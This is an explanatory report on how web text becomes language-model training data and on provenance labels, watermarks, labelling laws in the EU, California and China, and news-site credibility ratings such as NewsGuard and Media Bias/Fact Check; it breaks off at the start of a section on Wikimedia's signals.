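# Provenance and credibility labels in AI training data

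## How web pages become training data and what a label could add

Provenance and credibility labels are records that accompany a piece of content and describe where it came from or how far a reader can trust it. Examples include a cryptographic signature inside a photograph file and a rating organisation's score for a news site. Both were originally meant for human readers. Under a newer proposal, the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) would read the labels while assembling training text, in the hope of making the models better informed and harder to manipulate. At present, most web text reaches a model with no record of who wrote it.

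A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and many facts. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the public internet as the default source of text on that scale. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as sample conversations with good answers.

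In retrieval, software looks up documents when a user asks something and places them in the model's input next to the question. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training data, which changes the model's weights, from text supplied with a question, which does not. A retrieved page can arrive with its address attached, and the model can cite it. After training, the weights contain no pointer back to the documents that shaped them, so a label on training text can only influence the model before or during training.

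### One news article, from publication to corpus

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes a story on 4 March 2024 about lead in a town's tap water. The page has an address on the newspaper's domain, a date and a reporter's byline. Its HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page, repeats the author's name and the publication time in tags that readers don't see. The photograph at the top carries a signed origin label in a format called Content Credentials.

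The first machine to copy the page may well be a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known archive of this kind for free, and its October 2026 crawl covers 2.16 billion pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, explains in its account of building the FineWeb corpus that the raw archive files hold the full HTML along with metadata about the request. The files therefore keep the page's address, byline, date and hidden tags. They don't include the signed photograph, because HTML normally contains only a link to the image file, which holds the signature. The crawler also records the date of capture, which is easy to mistake later for the date of publication.

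Common Crawl publishes two smaller versions of each crawl alongside the raw files. One has each page's title, meta tags and links, and the other has its address, capture time and plain body text. Anyone can therefore download the meta tags for free, but they are in a separate file from the plain text.

Most of the loss happens in the next step, text extraction. An extraction program tries to identify the main text in the HTML and discards the rest, such as menus and cookie banners. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline over twelve years of Common Crawl, lists headers and footers among the material to remove. Extraction keeps a byline in the body of the article as ordinary text, but it probably removes one in the page header, and it removes the hidden tags in either case.

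Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared their own pipeline with four well-known ones (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and marked all four as lacking any step that extracts metadata. They were making a case for their own system, but the gap is real, and speed probably explains part of it. Resiliparse, a popular extraction program, runs about eight times as fast as its rival Trafilatura but does not reliably recover publication dates. Speed can't fully explain the gap, though, because Hugging Face used Trafilatura for FineWeb, and the date in those records is still the crawl date. Gan and colleagues used both programs, and their records keep the address, title and publication date, but they list no field for the author.

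Crawled pages then go through a series of filters. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the numbers for one complete pipeline. Ai2 is a nonprofit laboratory that releases its models together with their training data. For Olmo 3, it began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. The first filter compared each page's address with a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and the report describes no later use of the address. Later filters checked the text for length, share of symbols, repetition, stock spam phrases and language. Together the filters left 38.8 billion documents.

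Deduplication then cut the collection to 9.7 billion. This step matters for news stories because other sites reprint them. Ai2 first removed exact copies and then near-copies, such as the same text on several domains with different headers or footers. From each cluster of near-copies, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. If an aggregator site copied the tap-water story and the crawler visited the aggregator last, the surviving record would have the aggregator's address. Looking up a credibility rating by that address would then return the aggregator's rating instead of the original publisher's. Gan and colleagues' pipeline can cause the same error because it keeps whichever copy comes first in file order. Finally, Ai2 deleted passages of 500 bytes or more that recur in the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence. This would catch passages such as a standing biography at the foot of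 every article by the same reporter.

All of this can be avoided. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages. The builders reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts and kept a summary of the addresses and times at which crawlers had found each text. The record for one text can therefore list many places of origin, which is accurate for a reprinted news story.

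The article is then graded for quality. Ai2 sorted its web documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers using a quality classifier, a small program trained to separate good text from bad. It learned from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and from a general web corpus as examples of bad text. Such a classifier scores wording and doesn't check facts, so a well-written false report about the water supply can land in a higher tier than a clumsy true one. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, note that "quality" here often means resemblance to text that researchers already think well of, such as Wikipedia. They cite findings that such filters select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Ai2 drew 3.15 billion web documents from its graded pool, which supplied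 about three quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final pretraining mix.

By this stage a typical record has two parts. In *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a corpus with pages from 2025 crawls, one column holds the text and another holds the address, capture time and language score. Ordinary pretraining uses only the text column. Desai and colleagues wrote that most pretraining datasets include little or no metadata about context or provenance, whereas archivists have long treated recording provenance as a basic duty. That is a little harsh on corpora like this one, where the address is still in the file but never reaches the model. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of questions whose answers depend on location, points out that an address often reveals the country and the outlet, and that both disappear when a corpus becomes plain text.

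### Origin, credibility and permission

Anyone who plans to restore the missing information has to specify which kind. An origin label records who made a piece of content, with what tools, and what anyone changed afterwards, but not whether the content is true. A credibility label is a rater's judgement of how far to trust a source or a document. A permission label is a rights holder's statement of what others may do with the content, for example whether they may train AI on it.

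A page's origin, its accuracy and the permission to train on it are separate matters. A website might run a photograph of a flooded street, with a valid signature from the camera, under a caption that names the wrong city. The origin label is accurate, because that camera did take the picture, but the caption is false. A retired chemist's home page might have no signature or rating and still explain correctly how lead gets into drinking water. A developer who treats a signature as a mark of truth would misjudge both pages. A newspaper may also forbid training on its accurate story, while a site that garbled the story allows all crawlers.

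Labels can also be wrong, and this is well documented for permission labels. Kandpal and colleagues set out to build a corpus from text in the public domain or under open licences, and found what they call license laundering, in which someone who does not own a work redistributes it under a licence that the owner never gave. Accurate labels could also mislead. When they searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, a page could match because of a single freely licensed image, even if all of its text was under ordinary copyright. They eventually checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and dropped the rest. The same problem of scope is likely to affect origin and credibility labels. A signature on a photograph does not cover the article around it, and a rating of a newspaper is at best indirect evidence about one story in it.

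The quality tiers in pipelines like Ai2's are a developer's own scores for the wording of a text, so they fit none of these definitions. A high tier does not mean that the source is reliable.

### What a developer can do with a label

The crudest way to use a label is to drop the document. Blocklists already do this based on web addresses. In *CuraWeb*, a list of spam and adult domains reduced a collection of 41.4 billion unique documents to 39.1 billion. Dropping documents takes little computation and is easy to explain, but when the label is a poor guide, the model learns nothing from useful pages such as the chemist's home page.

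A gentler use is weighting, in which a document stays in the corpus but counts for more or less, usually because the developer repeats it or samples it less often. Ai2 weights documents by its own quality grades, and the web folders in its *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which it drew the Olmo 3 data, are named by topic and tier. Weighting by origin is rarer. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that "provenance mattered for weighting rather than admission". Its figures suggest that a strict rule would have been impractical. Of the model's roughly 1.35 billion training tokens of Tamil in Latin script, people had written about 0.02 billion, and the rest came from machine translation and from conversations generated by another model. A ban on machine-made text would have left about 1.5 percent of that material.

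Filtering and weighting both use the label and then discard it. Metadata conditioning instead puts the label into the training text. For example, the developer places each document's web address in front of it, and the model learns to predict the text given the address. In principle, the model can then learn that different sources make different claims, and can keep conflicting claims separate. *MAPLE* reports a modest but consistent benefit from this for news text, at the fairly small scales it tested, and recommends that developers stop removing this metadata.

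The last option leaves training alone and keeps the label in a separate index, for retrieval and for audit. A retrieval system can consult the index when it decides which pages to give the model. An auditor who finds a model repeating a false claim can search the corpus for documents that make the claim and see where they came from, but this only identifies documents that may have contributed. Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing a model's predictions to the training examples behind them as an open research problem. Common Crawl already has a similar index, though it labels quality rather than provenance. Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) introduced labels for quality and subject matter, computed with tools from IBM. They are stored in a separate table with one row per address, so the crawl itself is unchanged. A later post, Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations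 Examples* (2026), shows how to select only hosts that probably carry scientific medical content.

### Labels as a governance lever

People who write on AI policy call something a governance lever when acting on it can change how AI systems turn out. Labels qualify, and many parties can act on them. Publishers can attach labels or refuse permission to use their pages, and Kandpal and colleagues point to a sharp rise in websites blocking AI crawlers from mid-2023. Standards bodies set the format, raters supply the judgements, and regulators can require any of these parties to act. But a label can affect a model only if its developer uses it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how much discretion developers have over what to collect, how to process it and what counts as quality, and note that many of the people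 whose writing is used don't know it is in the training data.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer reads any labels at all. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the public documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average score was 8.9. Of 27 releases that made the weights public but little else, five adequately described how the developer acquired its data and none gave the mix of subject domains. Developers can also become less open. Meta named its data sources and their proportions in its report on the first Llama model, but not in later Llama reports. The scores measure documentation, so a low score doesn't show that a developer's practice was careless. The audit covered only models with downloadable weights, which excludes the closed models behind the most popular chatbots. Outsiders can see Ai2's pipeline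 because Ai2 is unusually open, but they can't tell how closely the pipelines at closed laboratories resemble it.

Whether labels belong in training depends on four questions. The first is whether labels cover enough of the web and can stay attached to the right text through crawling, extraction and deduplication. The second is whether they change a model's beliefs, since a model could learn to imitate the style of well-rated sources without treating their claims as more likely to be true. The third is whether labels can withstand gaming, because once a label influences what models assert, people will try to forge it, buy it or earn it with little effort. The fourth is who decides which sources count as credible, since that decision could affect the answers a model gives to everyone who uses it.

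## How origin labels work and what the law requires of them

The photograph at the top of the tap-water story carries a Content Credential, probably the most elaborate origin label in use. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, writes the standard and keeps the list that determines whose labels are trusted. The design suits photographs much better than text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use origin labels to train a language model.

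### Inside a Content Credential

Suppose the photographer's camera supports the standard and an editor later crops the picture on a laptop. The camera and the editing program each write a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion and lets companies define their own. Two kinds are compulsory: an actions assertion, which lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which ties the statements to the file's exact contents. Because the editor started from the camera's picture, the editing program also records it as a "parent" ingredient, so the history accumulates from one version to the next.

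The hard binding is a hash, a short number that a program computes from the bytes of a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the number is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single pixel produces an unrelated number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The program skips the bytes where the credential will sit, because a credential can't practically contain a hash of itself.

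The program then gathers references to the assertions into a structure called the claim and digitally signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is the technical name for a Content Credential. To check the photograph, a reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and tests the signature. The check fails if someone has altered a pixel or rewritten an assertion.

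A valid signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the file. A certificate, in the X.509 format that browsers use to check websites, links the key to a named holder, and a certificate authority vouches for the link. But anyone can set up a certificate authority, so the checking software needs a list of authorities to accept, and that list depends on an organisation's judgement. C2PA used to maintain its list informally. It now runs a public conformance programme, in which certificate authorities and the makers of cameras and software sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that they meet its requirements. The checking software can report a mathematically valid signature as untrusted if it comes from outside this chain.

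Certificates also expire, which would eventually invalidate the credential on an old photograph. To prevent this, the signer can add a timestamp from a separate authority, showing that the file and its manifest existed while the certificate was still valid. C2PA has a trust list for those authorities too. A training corpus may include files that are ten years old, so a developer who wanted to check their credentials would depend on signers having added timestamps.

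Hard bindings are designed to break easily. If the newspaper's website shrinks the photograph for phones without signing the result, the hash no longer matches. Social media platforms routinely make such changes, and the manifest is often lost in the process. C2PA's remedy is the soft binding, which identifies the picture by something that survives resizing. It uses either a watermark, which is an identifier hidden in the pixels, or a fingerprint, which a program computes from the picture's general appearance. Software can use either one to look up a copy of the manifest in a repository. There is no central repository, and in 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how software should find the right one. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result, which is feasible for a fact-checker with one photograph but not for a developer with a billion.

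### What a valid credential proves

A valid and trusted credential establishes that the holder of a certified key made certain statements about a file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. It doesn't establish that the statements are accurate. C2PA says that credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is true. If a photographer types the wrong town into the location field, the credential will contain the mistake and still be valid. A missing credential doesn't prove much either, because the scheme is voluntary and credentials get lost.

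The same C2PA document also states, more loosely, that a file with gaps in its history "can still be trusted based on the signer" of the latest credential. This is probably closer to how people will use credentials in practice. After the software has finished checking, the reader still has to decide how much to trust the named signer, a judgment that belongs in a credibility label.

The most useful field for training may be the one that records AI involvement. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out the standard values, with separate ones for content that a model made from scratch, existing content that a model altered, composites with at least one AI-generated element, and human edits. A newer AI-disclosure assertion can also include the model's name and the degree of human oversight, but only the type of model is compulsory. An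 editing tool can mark the affected region, such as a rectangle in an image, a few seconds of a video, or paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF. In principle, a developer could then keep the human-written paragraphs of a report and drop the others. However, the region field is optional because many editing programs don't track where a change begins and ends.

### Why text is harder

A JPEG or PDF can hold a manifest inside the file, but plain text has no obvious place for one. In 2025 C2PA listed text formats among those that can't hold an embedded credential. It offered a sidecar instead, which is a separate file stored next to the document or at an address given by the web server. Newer versions of the specification also describe how to write the manifest into the text itself using invisible Unicode characters.

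Either way, the hash covers the exact text, and web text soon changes. If the newspaper signed its tap-water article as well as the photograph, an extraction program could still cut a byline or a caption, and the hash would no longer match even though every remaining sentence was genuine. A reader who copies two paragraphs into a blog post leaves the sidecar behind. Training pipelines routinely take text apart, whereas a crawl keeps an image as a whole file or not at all.

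Statistical watermarks avoid the problem by putting the mark into the choice of words, but they work only for text that a language model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, describes the best-known scheme. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers don't notice the watermark because the split keeps changing. A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time and g of T tokens are green, the test statistic is z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4), the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the T/2 expected by chance.

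Detection is much more reliable on longer texts. In 200 tokens of unmarked writing, a detector should find about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A count of 140 gives a z-score of about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts. The same proportion in 20 tokens, or 14 green ones, gives a z-score of only 1.8, which about 6 percent of unmarked texts would reach. The scheme also works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as when it quotes a statute, and rewriting the text weakens the mark. Even when detection succeeds, the developer learns that a particular company's model produced the text, but not who asked for it, when, or whether a person checked it.

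A publisher could also simply declare where its text came from. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, Weekly (2026) described a proposed HTML attribute called ai-disclosure, with the values none, ai-assisted, ai-generated and autonomous. Authors could put it on any element of a page, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated sidebar would have different labels. An earlier proposal, IETF's *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), would have had the web server send a disclosure along with its response, but that draft has expired. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes technical standards for the internet.)

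Weekly presents the attribute as a voluntary declaration that would complement C2PA's cryptography, but a spammer could write "none" on everything. Because the attribute would be part of the HTML, which the raw crawl archives keep, a developer could read it for training with a small change to the extraction program. Progress looks slow. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* scheduled its first call for 11 May 2026, and the web-development blog shkspr.mobi has remarked on the lack of public movement. W3C notes that hosting the group doesn't imply endorsement.

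The most concrete deployment for text is in the office software Microsoft 365. Microsoft (2026) describes three marks, all invisible to the reader. Files that its assistant Copilot creates can carry a Content Credential, but this may not survive editing, because the C2PA standard doesn't yet support documents that several people edit at once. Office therefore adds its own provenance marker, a fixed identifier in the file's metadata that survives editing. The marker shows that someone created or edited the file with AI assistance, but not which parts, if any, a model wrote. A developer who excluded every marked file could lose a forty-page report in which Copilot had changed only one heading.

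The third mark is a watermark in the wording, which the underlying model adds as it generates the text. Microsoft warns that rewriting the text, converting the file or saving it in another program can remove marks. If an employee pastes a Copilot paragraph into a company web page, both kinds of metadata stay in the Word file, and only the watermark might reach a crawler. To detect it, the developer needs the tools of the company that built the underlying model.

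### Signing a whole dataset

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which dates from an early version of the standard, also covers labelling the training dataset itself. The concern is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to change how a model behaves. If a dataset is a single file, its builder computes a hash, puts it in a signed manifest and stores the manifest as a sidecar. For a dataset of many files, the manifest contains a collection hash, which is a list of addresses with the hash of the file at each one. A top-level manifest can refer to separate manifests for the training, test and evaluation portions. It can also cover the small batches in which the training program reads the data, because an attacker could do harm just by changing their order.

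The developer can then sign the finished model and name the dataset as an ingredient. C2PA's 2026 white paper describes how a generated picture's credential can also refer to the dataset. Someone who distrusts the picture could, in principle, follow these references back to a list of training files.

These measures protect the data only after it is signed. If an attacker's page was already on the web when the crawler arrived, the builder hashes and signs it with everything else. The signature also only fixes which files an auditor should analyse. The auditor still has to do the analysis, so the guidance makes too strong a claim when it suggests that signed portions make it possible to prove that nobody cherry-picked the data.

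C2PA acknowledges that a language model's training set may contain trillions of items, though its worked example has only one file in each portion. Hashing far more files would take relatively little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the 3.15 billion web documents that Ai2 drew for Olmo 3 would need about 100 gigabytes, compared with many terabytes for the text. The harder problem is that signing the dataset adds no information about individual pages, so a page that arrived without an author or a date still lacks both.

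### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) summarises its four duties, two of which concern marks on content. Providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The other two duties are to tell people when they are interacting with a machine and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.

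The law leaves wide gaps, at least for someone collecting web text. Providers don't have to mark output from tools that only assist with standard editing. Deployers don't have to label text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. If the regional newspaper had a chatbot draft its tap-water story and an editor checked it, readers would see no label, and the editor's changes could well weaken the watermark. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks on other people's content, but Article 50 doesn't bind them if they only distribute it. Article 50 also doesn't apply directly to models, only to complete systems. It doesn't cover a laboratory that only publishes a model's weights, so some text from freely downloadable models will probably keep reaching the web unmarked.

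Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, so the duty has covered those systems for only a few days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and they arrived late. Their cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), is dated 20 July and postpones formal adoption until the translations are ready. By 5 November the Commission had posted the guidelines in more than twenty languages.

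The practical details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate, as the European Commission explains. The law firm Freshfields reports in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that, under the final text, providers must combine at least two layers of marking where one technique isn't good enough alone. The metadata must carry a digital signature and a timestamp. IPTC (2026), the news industry's body for metadata standards, concludes that only C2PA's technology currently meets these metadata requirements, although the code doesn't name it.

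Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, gets an exception because it can't carry metadata. It needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, doesn't need even that. The threshold makes statistical sense because short texts perform badly in the calculation above. But it also exempts most product reviews, forum comments and social media posts, which are the kinds of text a spammer would generate in bulk.

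Providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. At present, anyone checking whether a text is AI-generated has to try each company's detector in turn. Freshfields's list of groups guaranteed unlimited free access includes regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but not AI developers with billions of pages to screen.

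Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the code's section for providers. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to that section by 18 November. Anthropic, whose Claude models mainly produce text, has in effect promised to watermark longer replies, put signed metadata on files that can hold it, and provide a detector. Signing the code does not show that a company has a working watermark. Microsoft has gone further in public by describing the three marks in Microsoft 365. The description cites Article 50, and Microsoft updated it on 1 December, the day before the grace period ended.

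### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, containing the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text, so it gives almost no help to a developer collecting text to train a language model.

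The 2025 amendments require some companies to read labels. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms, including search engines, must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users that it is available. They also may not knowingly strip it. A company such as Google, which runs a search engine and also trains models, will therefore need software that reads credentials at scale. The law requires it to use that software for people viewing content, but does not require it to do so when training models.

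China acted earlier, and its rules cover more. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to text as well as to images, audio and video. In many cases, providers must add a visible label, such as a notice at the start or end of a text. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated or the platform detects signs of AI, they must describe it as possible or suspected AI-generated content.

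These graded notices would be valuable to a corpus builder because they record uncertainty, which most labels don't. A visible notice inside the text might also survive extraction, unlike a signed manifest. But the Measures govern the generation and distribution of content, and they don't require developers to consult the labels when choosing training data.

### The labels that developers do have to read

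Article 50 doesn't require this either. Its duties apply when a person interacts with a system or when the system produces output, not when a developer collects training data. The Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms that the code creates no obligations beyond the Act. Under the code's closest measure, which IPTC quotes, signatories keep the metadata marks already on any content that serves as "input" and that their system then turns into something new. This would apply, for example, when a user uploads a signed photograph and asks for a new background. The measure would make little sense if "input" included training data, because a model doesn't transform a particular training page into a particular answer. A developer may still choose to read the marks, for instance to limit the amount of AI-written text in a corpus.

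The law is much more demanding about permission labels. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting the reservations of rights that EU copyright law allows. A publisher can use such a reservation to refuse text and data mining, and for content on the open web it must do so in a machine-readable way. The developer therefore has to look for a label before using the page. A separate code of practice for general-purpose models tells signatories to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website states which crawlers it admits, along with other suitable protocols. (Meta declined to sign that one in 2025, although it later signed the code on marking.)

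Other rules require disclosure. Article 53 also obliges these providers to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template asks large companies to name the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material or the developer used synthetic data. In China, rules from 2023 make providers explain the sources of their training data to regulators on request. An outsider could compare a list of domains with a list of credibility ratings to get some idea of how credible a model's sources were. But a developer can comply with all of these rules while training the model on plain text that doesn't indicate where it came from.

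Permission labels might still bring origin labels into the pipeline indirectly. The code for general-purpose models mentions reservations in metadata attached to individual files, and C2PA's guidance describes an assertion that allows, restricts or forbids AI training. If enough publishers used this assertion that developers had to honour it, the developers' software would have to open each file's manifest to check for a refusal. The same manifest would hold the signer's name, the date and the record of AI involvement, and keeping them would take little extra work.

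## How sources are rated for credibility and proposals to train on the ratings

A valid signature doesn't show how far to trust the signer. Several organisations rate the credibility of news sites and either sell their ratings or give them away. The best known is NewsGuard, an American company that media executives Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz launched in 2018. Its journalists rate whole websites from 0 to 100, and it has offered the ratings to AI companies since 2023.

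### How NewsGuard arrives at a score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish much false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
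| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

An analyst marks each criterion pass or fail, and the site's score is the total points for the criteria it passes. NewsGuard concedes that partial credit might be more precise, but considers it unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. A site also gets the points for any criterion that doesn't apply, such as labeling advertising when it has none. The company asks publishers for comment before it publishes a failing mark, and it explains each score in a written "Nutrition Label". It describes sites with 75 points or more as at least "generally credible" and sites below 60 as unreliable.

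The total score combines accuracy with openness. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, scores 80. Aaron Sibarium reported in the site's own *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* that it loses 7.5 points for disclosing its ownership only on its terms-of-service page and 12.5 for not disclosing its conservative perspective. Neither deduction is for false reporting. The regional newspaper with the tap-water story could also score 80 if it put its owner's name in the same obscure place and went a year without printing a correction. NewsGuard looks for at least one correction a year, so the newspaper would fail on corrections even if it had made no mistakes. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria and passed the other seven would still score 60, though in practice it would probably fail on corrections too and drop to 47.5. A developer who cares mainly about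 false content would do better to use the marks on the individual criteria, which NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists as part of the data on every rated publisher.

Many researchers reduce NewsGuard's score to two classes, split at 60. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, audited the database over time and across countries and advise against this. They note that a few sites with very high traffic, such as Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score close to 60. If a small revision moved one of them across that threshold, a filter set there would admit or drop every article on the site at once. They recommend using the full point score where possible, which for training would favour weighting sources by score over filtering them.

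NewsGuard says that it covers more than 35,000 sources, including television networks, podcasts and social media accounts, and that these account for over 95 percent of online engagement with news. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) puts the part that researchers use at about 12,000 news domains. The 95 percent figure applies to only nine countries, which NewsGuard (2023) listed as the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. Even in those countries, NewsGuard describes satire sites and platforms for users' own posts but doesn't score them. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of links shared on Twitter, notes that the scores don't cover non-news content or posts without a link, and don't measure the accuracy of individual articles.

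### Other raters and how far they agree

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that rates news sources for political bias and factual reporting. Its 10-point factual scale runs the opposite way to NewsGuard's, so higher scores mean less factual reporting. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low" factual reporting. Researchers like MBFC because its coverage is broad and its method is public. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses its ratings for those reasons, but cautions that they reflect one editorial framework and may miss differences between topics. For example, a site can be more careful about politics than about medicine.

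Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings. Besides NewsGuard and MBFC, they used Ad Fontes Media (another media-rating organisation), a blacklist called the Iffy index, a list compiled by academics, and 60 ratings by professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs of raters ran from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and MBFC. In Lin and colleagues' collection, NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites and MBFC 3,216, but only 1,691 sites were on both lists.

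The raters agree much more about which of two sites is more reliable than about how high a site must score to count as reliable. After Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the fact-checkers' sites fell below 0.6, against 29 percent of Ad Fontes Media's. Much of that difference probably comes from which sites each group chose to rate. But raters also disagree about the same site. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, got 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media, 0.38 on the academics' list and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

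Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one number per site, known as PC1. Three of the six sources rate more than one quality (bias and reliability, for instance), so there were 16 scales in all. Most sites had ratings on only some of them, and the first step was imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate based on the ratings that do exist. The second step was principal component analysis. If r₁ to r₁₆ are a site's ratings, the method looks for weights w₁ to w₁₆ such that the sum

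PC1 = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₆r₁₆

varies as much as possible from site to site, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The result, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the single number that preserves the most information about how the sites differ. It accounts for 68 percent of the variance in the 16 scales. Reuters gets 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, 0.00.

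PC1 covers 11,520 domains and is free, so it is an obvious option for a developer without a NewsGuard licence. But much of it is estimated. About 70 percent of the cells in the table were empty before imputation, counting one rating per source and leaving out the Iffy index. This is less worrying because the method recovered missing ratings fairly well in simulations by Lin and colleagues. Combining raters also corrects some obvious errors. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted site a perfect score on that scale. One of these was whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers rated 0 and which has a composite score of 0.15. However, averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include them.

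*Consensus Credibility Scores*, a larger composite from the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, covers 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. It averages ratings from many lists, including discussions among Wikipedia editors about which sites to cite. Much depends on small decisions made in converting each list to a common scale. For example, Science Feedback gave the maximum rating to every university in the 2023 Shanghai ranking, on the assumption that leading universities publish credible information. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a university's domain may also host student blogs and press releases that oversell a result.

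All of these ratings assume that everything on a website is equally credible, which Lin and colleagues admit is rarely or never true. They give the example of a low-quality site that reprints Associated Press stories. Deduplication makes the problem worse for training when it keeps the reprint and drops the original, because the story then carries only the low-quality site's rating.

### Wikimedia's signals

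Wikipedia's labels are much more fine-grained. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to companies through paid data services, attaches "credibility signals" to each article. Some record decisions by Wikipedia's volunteers, such as whether they have restricted who may edit the page. Others describe the latest editor, including the number of edits that person has made. In-house machine learning models add predictions, such as "revert risk", the probability that another editor will undo the latest change.

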